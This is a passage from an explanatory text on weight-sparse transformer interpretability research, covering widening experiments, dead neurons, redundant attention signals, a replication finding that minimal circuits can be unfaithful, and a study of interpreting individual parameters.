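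Gao and colleagues then widened the models while keeping the number of layers and the number of non-zero weights the same. The wider models predicted code better and had smaller circuits, which agrees with the neuron-splitting experiments by Kong and co-workers. But dividing the same number of non-zero weights among more neurons gave each neuron fewer connections, so the comparison can't separate the effect of width from the effect of having fewer connections per neuron. In ordinary widening, each neuron gains connections as the layers around it grow. The result therefore does not show that an ordinary transformer's neurons become clearer with width.

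Training under this pressure left many neurons dead, although the researchers tried to prevent this by letting each neuron keep at least four non-zero weights. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other things. Gao and co-workers suggest that much wider layers might remove the remaining overlap, since their layers have thousands of neurons while sparse autoencoders often have millions of features.

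The model's attention layers also had some redundancy. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, one layer repeated a signal from an earlier layer. Deleting the repeated signal raised the model's loss by 0.004, but replacing it with a rescaled version of the earlier signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. The repeated signal was thus largely redundant, but the model still depended on it.

Small circuits may make a model's division of work look neater than it is. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results on natural-language tasks such as choosing the right pronoun. It also presented four lines of evidence that searching for the smallest circuit can give a misleading account of how the full model does the task. Such a search can leave out neurons that normally take part.

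*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of circuits. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models had an interpretation that passed the paper's tests, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models such as Pythia-70M. This suggests that sparse training makes a model's parts easier to interpret, even if the circuit search is flawed. But sparse training takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training to reach the same ability, so the language models people use are not trained this way.
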